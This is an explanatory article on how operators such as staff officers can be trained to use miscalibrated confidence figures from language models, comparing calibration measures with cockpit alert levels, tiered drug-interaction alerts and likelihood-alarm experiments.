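# Training Operators to Use AI Confidence Cues That Are Miscalibrated

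## Confidence cues, alert levels and miscalibration

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can attach a confidence figure to their answers. For example, a planning officer might ask one how many days of fuel a brigade has left and get the reply "six days, 90% sure". The 90% looks like something the officer could act on, and whoever trains the officer's staff has to decide whether to teach them to trust such figures, discount them or ignore them.

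How far an operator should trust a confidence figure of 90% depends on how often the model is right when it gives one. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) put 41 questions about a folder of finance and insurance documents to models from six companies, three times each, and required a confidence figure from 0 to 100 with every answer. Sánchez names defence staff work as the next setting to test. When the folder held only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave a confidence of 90 or more for all 123 of its answers, with an average of 98.5, but about 83% of the answers were right. Part of the shortfall may come from the automatic grader, which failed some correct answers because they gave a date or an amount in an unexpected form. Even with better grading, an officer who sorted the answers by confidence would have found right and wrong ones together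 in the 90 to 100 band.

The officer is an operator, meaning a person who receives a system's output and decides what to do with it. Pilots and clinicians are operators too. A confidence cue is anything a system shows to indicate how likely its output is to be right, such as a percentage, a colour band or a hedge (a word or phrase like "probably" or "I think"). A cue that the model itself gives as a number is usually called stated confidence.

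Pilots and nurses already work with alert levels in cockpits and on hospital monitors. These are fixed categories, such as warning, caution and advisory, each tied to a trained response. Engineers decide in advance what puts a condition into a category, and instructors teach the category and the response together. Nobody set criteria like these for the 90% in the fuel answer, which the model generated as text, just as it generated "six days".

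Operators can make two kinds of error with such a cue. Over-reliance (misuse, in some studies) means accepting wrong output, and under-reliance (disuse) means rejecting correct output. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, draw on earlier experiments to argue that an answer's wording pushes people toward both errors, because they tend to act on a wrong answer that sounds confident and double-check a right one that sounds hesitant. A single error of either kind doesn't prove that an operator used the cue badly. If answers marked 90% really are right nine times in ten, an operator who sensibly accepts all of them will still accept one wrong answer in ten. Anyone judging a training course therefore has to look at error rates over many decisions.

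### Urgency, severity and likelihood

A coloured band on a screen can mean at least three things: how soon someone must act, how bad the consequences could be, or how likely the claim is to be true. OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2*, a standard message format for public warnings such as tsunami alerts, requires a separate field for each. Urgency runs from "Immediate" through "Expected", which calls for action within the hour, to "Future" and "Past". Severity runs from "Extreme" to "Minor". Certainty runs from "Observed" through "Likely" (a probability above about 50%) and "Possible" (50% or less) to "Unlikely". All three fields also allow "Unknown".

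The urgency, severity and confidence fields vary independently. Suppose a model reads an engineer report and concludes that a bridge on the planned route cannot carry loaded tank transporters. The problem is urgent if the column crosses tonight but not if it crosses in three weeks. It is severe if there is no other bridge and minor if a detour adds an hour. The confidence cue estimates only how likely it is that the model has read the report correctly.

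Colour makes it easy to confuse confidence with urgency. An operator whose earlier training tied amber to "act soon" may read an amber confidence band as a moderately important problem, when it means only that the model's confidence was 60%. Green is probably worse, because a display that shows high confidence in green will put a green mark beside "ammunition runs out on day three", and the operator may take it to mean there is no problem.

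The certainty field also describes how likely the event is, which can differ from how likely the model's answer is to be right. If a model's output gives a river a 60% chance of flooding, with 90% confidence, the 60% is the probability of a flood and the 90% is the model's confidence in that forecast. Staff need to know which of the two they are looking at before calibration training can help them.

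### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives a confidence of *p*, a fraction *p* are right. If a model gives 100 answers a confidence of 90% each and only 70 are right, it is overconfident, a form of miscalibration in which confidence is higher than accuracy. A model can also be underconfident, with confidence lower than its accuracy. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (November 2026) found both when models guessed who wrote a passage. Anthropic's Claude models were underconfident, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was overconfident, with an average confidence of 43% and an accuracy of 5%.

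Calibration is a property of a set of answers rather than of any single answer. An officer who learns that a model's "90%" answers have been right only 70% of the time can expect about 30 of the next 100 such answers to be wrong, but won't know which ones.

Suppose another model answers the same 100 questions and also gets 70 right. It marks 50 answers 95%, and 48 of those are right. It marks the other 50 answers 85%, and only 22 of those are right. Its average confidence is also 90%, so it is just as overconfident overall. But it is far more useful, because an officer with time to check 50 answers can check the ones marked 85% and find 28 of the 30 errors. This is possible because the model's confidence cue has good discrimination, meaning that it separates right answers from wrong ones well, whatever the numbers on it.

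### Four measures

Four measures cover most of what researchers report about confidence. All four use the stated confidence in each answer, *p*, which ranges from 0 to 1, and whether the answer was right, *y*, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. *N* is the number of answers.

**Calibration gap.** Take average confidence and subtract accuracy. A positive result means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, write it as

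$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)$$

For both models above the gap is 0.90 − 0.70 = +0.20.

**Expected calibration error (ECE).** Sort the answers into bands by stated confidence and set each band beside the share of its answers that proved right. The result is a reliability table. For each band, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy, drop the sign, and average the differences, with larger bands counting for more:

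$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here *n_b* is the number of answers in band *b*, acc(*b*) their accuracy and conf(*b*) their average confidence. The model that always gives 90% has one band and an ECE of 0.20. For the model with two bands, the differences are 0.01 at 95% and 0.41 at 85%, which average to 0.21.

ECE ignores the sign of each error, so a given value can reflect a mixture of over- and underconfidence, as *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) points out. The gap between average confidence and accuracy keeps the sign, but errors in opposite directions cancel. If half of a model's answers have 95% confidence and are right 75% of the time, and the other half have 65% confidence and are right 85% of the time, the gap is zero and the ECE is 0.20. A trainer needs both figures, and preferably the reliability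 table, because ECE also changes with how the confidence bands are chosen.

**Brier score.** For each answer, take the distance between the stated confidence and what happened, square it, and average. Lower is better:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

At 90% confidence, a wrong answer adds 0.81 to the total and a right one adds 0.01, so confident errors make up most of the total. The model that always gives 90% confidence, with 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, has an average score of (70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.25.

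The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as on calibration and discrimination. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows that a model with accuracy *a* that always gives the same confidence *q* has a Brier score of *q*² + *a*(1 − 2*q*). If *q* is 0.9 and accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the score improves from 0.25 to 0.17, although the cue is as uninformative as before. A newer model may therefore have a better Brier score only because it makes fewer mistakes.

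**AUROC.** The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", but Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain it more simply as a bet. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets you would win, and a tie counts as half a win:

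$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(p^{+} > p^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p^{+} = p^{-})$$

Here *p*⁺ is the confidence on the right answer and *p*⁻ the confidence on the wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The model with two bands has 70 × 30 = 2,100 possible pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 1,344 of them and ties in 712. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (1,344 + 356) / 2,100, or 0.81. For the model that always gives 90%, every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5.

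AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it doesn't measure calibration. If 95% and 85% were replaced with 20% and 10%, it would still be 0.81.

### The model that always gives its average

One more model completes the set. It too gets 70 of 100 answers right, and it marks every one of them 70%.

| Cue (100 answers, 70 right) | Calibration gap | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
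| Always 90% | +0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 95% or 85% | +0.20 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.81 |
| Always 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |

This model is perfectly calibrated, because all its answers fall in one band where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.70. But the cue can't help an officer tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. A rule to check every answer below a certain confidence will send all 100 answers for checking or none. The 70% figure helps the staff decide whether to use the model and how many hours to set aside for checking, but they could get it from a line in the user manual. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated the same case with 100,000 questions and confidence fixed at the average of 50%, and got an ECE of 0.00 and an AUROC of 0.50.

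The Brier column holds a surprise. It puts the useless "always 70%" ahead of the model whose two bands would lead an officer to nearly every error. The reason appears when the score is split into parts, a method from weather forecasting that Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, apply to language models:

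$$\text{BS} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability measures squared calibration error. Resolution measures how far the accuracy of each band lies from overall accuracy, so it is higher when the cue separates answers that are likely to be right from those that are likely to be wrong. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right, and at 70% accuracy it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. "Always 70%" has no calibration error and no resolution, so its score is 0.21. For the two-band model, resolution lowers the score by 0.068 but poor calibration raises it by 0.084, giving 0.226, which is slightly worse.

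For a trainer, poor discrimination is a more serious problem than poor calibration. Training can in principle make up for poor calibration, provided that the pattern holds steady from week to week. If staff learn from the reliability table to read "95%" as 96% and "85%" as 44%, the calibration penalty disappears and the Brier score of the cue, as they now read it, drops to 0.14, the best of the cues compared. Training cannot supply discrimination that a cue lacks, so there is no similar lesson for "always 70%", which shows the same number for every answer.

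Real models come close to the constant case. Ghosh and colleagues tested small open models from the Qwen2.5 family on 842 questions, of which the models got about 28% right. The confidence that the models expressed in words had about half the ECE of the agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question (0.033 against 0.068), because it clustered near the average. But its resolution was also about half as large, and its Brier score was worse.

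A confidence cue can also vary without indicating which answers are right. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to the age and gender of their writers. In the plain version of the task, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 64% confidence and 63% accuracy. Its confidence varied from answer to answer, but across four versions of the task this variation had no detectable relation to whether the answer was right. Three short texts are too few to establish how common this is, but the result shows that a close match between average confidence and accuracy is no reason to trust a cue.

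Training a model for better calibration does not necessarily help either. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three open models mostly gave one of a few high confidence values, whether their answers were right or wrong. When they trained one of the models with a reward for calibrated confidence, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. A supplier could truthfully advertise that model as better calibrated, even though its stated confidence would be no more useful to an officer deciding which answers to check.

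The 90% beside the fuel estimate therefore raises two questions for whoever runs the course. Can operators use a language model's confidence as they would an engineered alert, to decide when to act, when to check and when to leave an answer alone? And how should people learn to use the number when nobody can assume it is accurate?

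## What cockpit and hospital alert levels tell trained operators

Section 25.1322 of the US federal aviation regulations sorts the alerts in an airliner's cockpit by how soon the crew must respond. The current text, the Federal Aviation Administration's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131*, took effect in January 2011 and applies mainly to designs that manufacturers have submitted since then. It sets three levels:

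| Level | Crew awareness | Crew response | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediate | Immediate | Red |
| Caution | Immediate | Later | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | Needed, but not at once | Perhaps later | Any except red or green |

A warning or caution must get the crew's attention through at least two senses, so a light comes with a sound or a vibration. The crew must be able to acknowledge and silence the cue, unless it has to be continuous. The alert must disappear when the condition does. An advisory is usually just a message in a place that pilots scan from time to time.

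These definitions don't include likelihood. If a hydraulic fault appears in amber and an engine fire in red, the crew has longer to deal with the hydraulic fault, but the colours don't indicate which alert is more likely to be real. The US Department of Transportation's *Consideration for Alerting* (2013) reproduces the FAA's test for colours in helicopters, which assigns red if the pilot must act immediately and amber if the pilot must act but can wait. Unlike the standard cockpit levels, some alarms do show how likely they are to be correct.

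### Who worries about whether the alert is true

Most of the work on whether crews can trust an alert happens before the aircraft enters service. The rule requires designers to minimise the effects of false alerts, which are caused by a fault in the alerting system, and of nuisance alerts, which occur when the system is working as designed but are unnecessary in the circumstances. Designers must also let the crew suppress an alert caused by such a fault, using a control that nobody could operate by accident or out of habit.

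The FAA's guidance on meeting the rule, Advisory Circular 25.1322-1, *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), isn't binding, but it describes a method that the agency will accept. Under the circular, the reliability of an alert should match the safety objectives of the function it protects. Manufacturers should consider what happens if the alert fails to appear, if it malfunctions, and if a single failure disables both a system and its alert. They should also consider how crews might misread alerts, and leave no foreseeable way for a crew to take one engine's fire warning as a fire in another engine. They should then test the alerts, singly and in combination, on pilots of varied experience and check that each alert leads to the right procedure.

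The circular treats trust as part of an alert's integrity. Frequent false or nuisance alerts add to the crew's workload and lower their confidence in the system, so the crew may ignore a real alert. Neither the rule nor the circular gives pilots a percentage to apply in flight. Pilots have to respond to the alert, and the manufacturer has to make it dependable enough for an immediate response to be sensible.

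The FAA also limits how alert colours can be used. Airbus asked to use red failure flags that would need an immediate response in some operations but not in others. The agency refused, explaining in its notice of the final rule, also titled *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), that a flag with two meanings would slow pilots down and make mistakes more likely. But it dropped its proposed ban on amber advisories after Boeing and Airbus pointed out that no known accident had come from confusing a caution with an advisory.

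### One response for each level

The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS, or ACAS in international documents) is the clearest example of an alert level with a trained response. TCAS tracks nearby aircraft and issues two kinds of alert. The first, a traffic advisory, appears between 20 and 48 seconds before the closest point of approach, according to the *ACAS Safety Letter*. The crew then looks for the other aircraft and prepares for a possible resolution advisory, which is an instruction about vertical speed, such as to climb or descend.

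The *ACAS II Bulletin*, issued for pilots and controllers by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, tells pilots not to manoeuvre in response to a traffic advisory. The crew must keep following the controller's instructions, must not use the traffic display to work out their own way round the other aircraft, and should ask the controller if in doubt.

During a resolution advisory, by contrast, the pilot may leave the controller's clearance and must follow the advisory promptly. If it calls for a change in vertical speed, the pilot has five seconds to start, as the international pilots' federation notes in *TCAS pilot training issues*. The controller must not try to modify the flight path. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, explains in a letter that a pilot must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction because, if both aircraft have the system, their advisories are coordinated.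 A pilot who descends against an instruction to climb may therefore be heading for the other aircraft as it descends to avoid a collision.

Pilots have to do this even though some of the alerts are unnecessary, as EUROCONTROL's *Overview of ACAS II* (2014) acknowledges. A collision does tend to be more likely after a resolution advisory than after a traffic advisory, since the aircraft are closer together. But the pilot's job doesn't depend on estimating that likelihood. The collision-avoidance algorithms assume a standard response with a set delay and acceleration, and a pilot who stopped to wonder whether the alert was real would use up the time allowed for responding.

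When airlines introduced ACAS, poor crew training caused several operational problems, according to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)*. ICAO then drew up training guidelines, and the UK guidance now sets objectives for what pilots must be able to do, with separate ones for traffic advisories and resolution advisories. The UK syllabus also teaches pilots the heights above the ground at which ACAS withholds particular advisories, and the height below which it makes no spoken announcements.

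In July 2002 a Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The controller had told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed them to climb and the 757's crew to descend, but the Tupolev's crew kept descending. *T154 / B752, en-route, Uberlingen Germany, 2002* records that they had completed familiarisation training on TCAS but had never practised with it in a simulator, because their operator's simulator didn't have it. Practice might not have saved them, given the controller's instruction, but because they had only taken a classroom course, they first faced that conflict in flight.

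Pilots can also respond in the right direction but too hard. According to the pilots' federation, one crew responded to a resolution advisory by pitching their aircraft from 4.4 degrees nose up to 17.8 degrees nose down in seven seconds, far more than any advisory requires. The manoeuvre and recovery injured 21 people. So the drill has to cover how hard to respond as well as in which direction.

### Drug alerts with and without tiers

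Hospitals have better data than cockpits because their software logs what clinicians do with each alert. When a clinician prescribes a drug, the ordering system checks it against the patient's other drugs and shows an alert if two of them interact. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009) examined 71,350 of these alerts from two academic medical centres over a year in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*. Both centres used the same checking service, but only one sorted its alerts into tiers by severity. At the other, every alert interrupted the clinician in the same way, according to *Impact of Tiering on Inpatient DDI Alerts* (2007), a set of slides from the US health research agency AHRQ.

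*Presenting Drug Drug Interaction Alerts to Clinicians According to Severity Level* (Paterno, 2006) describes how three tiers of alerts worked in the outpatient clinics of the same hospital group. In the top tier, for drug pairs that nobody should ever take together, the button to continue stayed inactive until the clinician agreed to stop one of the drugs. This is known as a hard stop. In the middle tier, the clinician could keep both drugs but had to give a reason. The lowest tier displayed a line of information that needed no keystrokes.

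The two hospitals in the 2009 comparison had very different acceptance rates:

| Alerts that clinicians accepted | Tiered hospital | Untiered hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |
| Overall | 29% | 10% |

The 100% acceptance rate does not measure what clinicians understood, because the software would not let them do anything but accept. Paterno gives the same reason for an identical 100% in the outpatient clinics. A slide on the inpatient results, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, labels the two top-tier figures "hard stop" and "not a hard stop".

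The hard stop can't account for the overall gap, though, because there were too few top-tier alerts to move the average. They were only 0.2% of the total, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Overriding Alerts…Like Surfin' the Web* (2009), which would be about 60 of the 31,876 alerts at the tiered hospital. The overall rate was 29%, the same as for moderately severe alerts.

Those moderately severe alerts are the better evidence because clinicians at both hospitals were free to override them. Clinicians at the tiered hospital accepted nearly three times as many. The slide's explanation is fewer interruptions, and tiering can remove many of them. In the outpatient clinics, 77% of 16,603 alerts fell in the lowest tier and interrupted nobody. But the two hospitals had different staff, and nobody had assigned the tiers at random, so some of the gap may have other causes. Acceptance also doesn't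 establish good judgement, because the logs record whether a clinician changed the order but not whether the change was right for the patient.

A randomised trial in Philadelphia shows how that distinction can affect patients. Penn Medicine gave nearly 2,000 clinicians either a "nearly hard stop" or the existing pharmacist intervention when they tried to combine the blood thinner warfarin with an antibiotic that interacts with it. Clinicians left the order cancelled for at least ten minutes after 57.2% of alerts with the nearly hard stop, against 13.5% without it. The university's review board ended the trial after six months because the stop had delayed treatment for four patients. A hard stop changes clinicians' behaviour without teaching them anything, and it blocks them even when they are right to object.

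### When a hospital weakened its tiers

Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had spent about two decades refining its own tiered alerts. On 31 May 2015 it moved to Epic's commercial record system, with a list of interactions from another supplier. The new system also had three tiers, but as the hospital had set it up, alerts in all three interrupted the clinician, none blocked an order, and giving a reason was optional. The tiers differed only in colour, icon and label. The alerts also came later than before, in a batch when the clinician signed the orders, and one click could dismiss them all.

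Interruptions rose from about 2 per 100 orders to about 11. Acceptance of the most severe alerts fell from 100% to 8.4%. The loss of the hard stop exaggerates that fall, because the hard stop had forced clinicians to accept those alerts. But acceptance also fell from 29.3% to 7.5% in the middle tier, where clinicians could override the alert in both systems.

Acceptance must have fallen partly because the new list was much longer and its alerts were less important, so clinicians were right to dismiss more of them. But acceptance also fell for the same pairs of drugs, from 31.7% to 17.9% for the antibiotic ciprofloxacin with warfarin, and from 29.6% to 8.9% for the antidepressant citalopram with the stomach drug omeprazole.

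The number of alerts may also have lowered acceptance, and the hospital was able to test this. On 1 March 2016 it turned off the lowest tier, which halved the interruptions from drug-interaction alerts. Acceptance rose only from 9.1% to 12.7% in the top tier and from 6.9% to 9.2% in the middle tier. Either low acceptance was mostly due to something else, such as the timing, the single click or the weak difference between tiers, or clinicians who had lost trust in the alerts didn't regain it when the number fell. The hospital had changed all of these features on the same day, so its logs can't be used to separate their effects.

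The Boston clinicians still had three levels with names and colours, but they could continue past an alert at any level with the same click. Coloured confidence bands on a language model's answers, such as green, amber or red beside a fuel estimate, have the same problem unless somebody decides what staff must do differently at each colour.

### A checklist for any other cue

The cockpit and hospital cases suggest five questions to ask about a cue before building a course on it.

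1. **Does each level have a fixed meaning?** A familiar label isn't enough. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* ran the same 130 prescriptions through several commercial databases. One rated about 45% of the interactions it found as "major", and another rated 5.5% of them that way. There isn't even agreement on how many severity levels to have or what to name them, as Phansalkar, Desai and colleagues (2013), in *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*, noted. A clinician who learned "major" on one system would misread it on the next.

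2. **Is the task bounded?** TCAS deals with one kind of event, and pilots know the heights at which it goes quiet. An error rate applies only to the sort of case on which somebody measured it, so a cue that can appear beside an answer to any question at all has no single error rate to teach.

3. **Does anyone know how often the cue is wrong?** Override rates don't settle this. At University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium, clinicians overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts for "very severe" interactions, as Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues (2022), in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, found. That could be dangerous under-reliance or good sense. To tell which, someone has to judge the alerts themselves. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* did so, and found that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next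 regular visit. In the other cases, either somebody was already dealing with the problem or the alert wasn't relevant. With alerts like those, a clinician who overrode most of them would be using them well.

4. **Does each level have one response, different from the response to the next level?** A traffic advisory means look and wait, and a resolution advisory means follow the instruction. An instructor can watch a pilot in a simulator and mark the response right or wrong. If the response is "use your judgement" at every level, there is much less to teach and almost nothing to mark.

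5. **Does someone control changes, and tell the operators about them?** TCAS version 7.0 had a spoken advisory, "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which always meant that the pilot should climb or descend more slowly. Some pilots did the reverse. Learmount, in *Eurocontrol forced to reissue guidance on correct responses to anti-collision alerts*, describes an Airbus A319 pilot who responded to it by climbing much faster and came close to a collision. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) lists these reversed responses among the reasons for the next version, which replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off". The FAA judged that crews would need only a short notice such as a bulletin, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Reissuing the advice had not been enough, and the lasting repair was to change the alert.

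The 90% beside the fuel estimate does badly on this list. It has no fixed meaning, because one model's 90% answers may be right far more often than another's. The officer can ask about fuel, bridges or enemy intentions and get the same sort of figure each time. No procedure sets different responses for 90% and 80%, and the supplier may update the model between exercises. A headquarters can fix some of this by restricting the questions, setting a response for each confidence band and keeping the model to one version. But somebody still has to measure the error rate on the kinds of questions the staff ask.

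## Alarms and aids that report how likely they are to be right

Manufacturers can't always make an alarm reliable enough for operators to follow without question. When a hazard is rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms, and operators who hear enough of them may stop responding. To remedy this, researchers since the 1980s have been testing alarms that also show how likely they are to be right. These estimates resemble a language model's stated confidence.

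### Why most alarms for a rare event are false

Suppose a monitoring system makes 10,000 checks, and 1% of them involve a real problem. The system detects 95% of the real problems and raises a false alarm in 5% of the normal checks.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real problem | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No problem | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms are true, or about 16%. Researchers call this share the positive predictive value (PPV). If *b* is the share of checks with a real problem (the base rate), *h* the share of real problems that the system detects, and *f* the share of normal checks that set off a false alarm, then

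$$\text{PPV} = \frac{b\,h}{b\,h + (1-b)\,f}$$

If the system caught every real problem, the share of true alarms would rise only from 16% to 17%. Cutting false alarms from 5% of normal checks to 1% would raise it to 49%. If the original system were moved unchanged to a place where 30% of checks had a real problem, 89% of its alarms would be true. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) point out in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* that the share depends on the base rate as well as on the technology. An operator who learns the share in one setting therefore can't assume that it holds in another.

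Raising an alarm's threshold reduces false alarms but makes the system miss more real problems. Designers usually consider a miss worse, so they set the threshold low and accept the false alarms.

### What false alarms do to operators

Operators who have had many false alarms respond to later alarms more slowly or less often, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Some operators turn the alarm off. *ATC Signaling Systems*, a review for the FAA (Ruskin, Corvin and Rice, 2020), cites the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, where a gas alarm had been inhibited for a year before the disaster so that false alarms wouldn't disturb the crew at night.

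*Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2010) measured how people's responses to alarms vary with the share of alarms that are true. In a Berlin laboratory, 56 participants ran a simulated chemical plant. They ordered chemicals, which required timed subtractions, while an automatic system inspected containers of the finished product. A red light signalled a faulty container. Participants could click to repair it or carry on with the orders, but they could not check whether the alarm was right. Each participant worked with one of five systems, whose alarms were true 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time.

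When alarms were true 70% or 90% of the time, participants acted on more than 90% of them. When alarms were true less often, participants acted on a share close to the share they believed to be true. Psychologists call this probability matching, and it is usually a poor strategy. Suppose 80 of 100 alarms are true, and a missed fault is as bad as an unnecessary repair. An operator who acts on every alarm makes 20 mistakes. One who acts on 80 alarms chosen at random makes 16 unnecessary repairs and misses 16 faults, for a total of 32 mistakes.

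If the two mistakes have different costs, acting on an alarm is worthwhile when the probability *p* that it is true satisfies

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

Here *C*<sub>false</sub> is the loss from acting on a false alarm and *C*<sub>miss</sub> is the loss from ignoring a true one. If the loss from a miss is 20 times as large, the operator should act on any alarm with more than about a 5% chance of being true, which includes every alarm in the 16% example. An operator who matched probabilities by acting on only 16% of those alarms would ignore about 80 of the 95 real problems the system caught.

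Wiczorek and Manzey also asked participants how much they trusted the alarms. Participants' estimates of how often the alarms were true predicted their behaviour, but trust did not explain the link. Trust was lowest for the system that was right half the time, even though participants ignored more of the alarms from systems that were right even less often. It is therefore more useful for an instructor to ask operators how often they think an alarm is right than whether they trust it.

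The cry-wolf effect isn't inevitable. Ruskin and colleagues describe a 2009 study of air traffic control records that found no strong sign of it, despite the false alerts. Because the controllers were watching the traffic themselves, they had often begun to deal with a conflict before the alert appeared. In four laboratory experiments with 256 people, Manzey and colleagues found that participants ignored far fewer alarms when they could check the underlying data, although this depended on how much other work they had.

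### Adding a second threshold

A likelihood alarm uses the same kind of detector but sorts its alarms by the strength of the evidence. Suppose the detector gives each container a score that is higher when a fault is more likely. An ordinary alarm has one threshold, with a green light below it and a red light above it. A likelihood alarm can keep that threshold and add a higher one. Scores between the two produce a yellow light, for "possibly faulty", and scores above the higher threshold produce a red light.

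The total number of alerts stays the same, but a red light is more likely to be right than the single alert was, and a yellow light is less likely to be. In language-model terms, the second threshold improves the cue's discrimination. Counting green, this alarm has three stages and the ordinary one has two. Yellow here means a fault is less likely than under a red light, whereas amber in a cockpit means the crew has more time than under a red one.

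Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested likelihood alarms in 1988 on just four participants, who did a tracking task while monitoring a display of four numbers for a signal. They concluded that these alarms can help people divide their attention between tasks and don't necessarily add to the load. But the advantage over an ordinary alarm appeared only when the tracking was difficult.

*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, later compared the two kinds of alarm in the Berlin laboratory's chemical plant. Participants with a two-stage alarm that was true 43% of the time acted on about 70% of alarms. Those with a three-stage alarm built on the same first threshold acted on 99% of red alarms, which were true 88% of the time, and 31% of yellow ones, which were true 29% of the time. They ignored more alarms in total than the two-stage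 group, but most of the alarms they ignored were false.

Wiczorek and colleagues then added a fourth stage. They gave 44 students a two-, three- or four-stage alarm, all with the same underlying detector, and 30% of the containers were faulty. The students again had no way to check an alert. For every 100 containers, each system produced 68 alerts:

| Alarm | Light | Alerts | Share true | Alerts acted on |
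|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three-stage | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four-stage | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students made the fewest wrong decisions with the four-stage alarm and the most with the two-stage one. Nearly all of the improvement came from making fewer unnecessary repairs. If the students chose at random among alerts of the same colour, the counts in the table imply about 22 unnecessary repairs with the two-stage alarm, 11 with the three-stage alarm and 9 with the four-stage alarm. The number of missed faults, which matters more for safety, did not differ significantly.

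The students with the four-stage alarm seem to have used it as if it had only two stages. They acted on red and most amber alarms, and treated yellow almost like green. This suggested a simpler two-stage alarm, with its single threshold set at the middle threshold of the four-stage alarm. The laboratory tested this design in a later experiment with 60 students. About 69% of its alarms were true, and students acted on practically all of them. They missed fewer faults than the groups with the ordinary two-stage, three-stage or four-stage alarm, even though the new alarm left more faults unflagged than any of the others. The four-stage alarm still did better overall than the ordinary two-stage one, but the three-stage alarm did not reliably do so.

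Part of the benefit of a graded alarm may come from where it sets the threshold for acting, rather than from the number of grades. Designers still have a reason to keep the grades, because an alarm with a single high threshold stays silent during some real emergencies, and few manufacturers would want to be held responsible for that.

### Using likelihood to decide what to check

A staff officer can usually check a model's answer, given time. The chemical plant participants without a "check" button had to act on the alert or ignore it. Another group in the first comparison of two-stage and three-stage alarms could open a picture of the container's contents and see for certain whether it was faulty. With the two-stage alarm, they checked 92% of alarms. With the three-stage alarm, they checked 92% of yellow alerts but only 37% of red ones, and acted on the rest without checking.

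Wrong decisions were then equally rare with both alarms, but participants with the likelihood alarm completed more orders in the other task because they had spent less time checking. An officer would use a confidence cue with good discrimination in much the same way.

But in that experiment, checking was quick and conclusive. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey made checking more burdensome in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information* and found no advantage for likelihood alarms over ordinary ones. Checking a fuel estimate in a headquarters may take an hour and still leave some doubt, so there is reason not to expect the same gain there without testing for it.

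### Why pilots gained nothing from a third stage

The clearest negative result comes from aviation. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reports two experiments, each with 12 student pilots. As a stand-in for flying, the pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on target while a small traffic display showed approaching aircraft. A colour or voice alert warned of any aircraft predicted to come within three miles. The pilots used a two-stage alert on one day and a three-stage alert on another. The three-stage version added an amber border, or the words "traffic traffic", for cases that were hard to judge.

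Pilots were no better at detecting conflicts with a three-stage alert than with a two-stage one. In the first experiment, their tracking was slightly worse with three stages, with an average error of 282 compared with 265 for two. In the second, where the alert gave more false alarms and fewer misses, the third stage made them less accurate when tracking was difficult. Sorkin and colleagues had found the opposite pattern.

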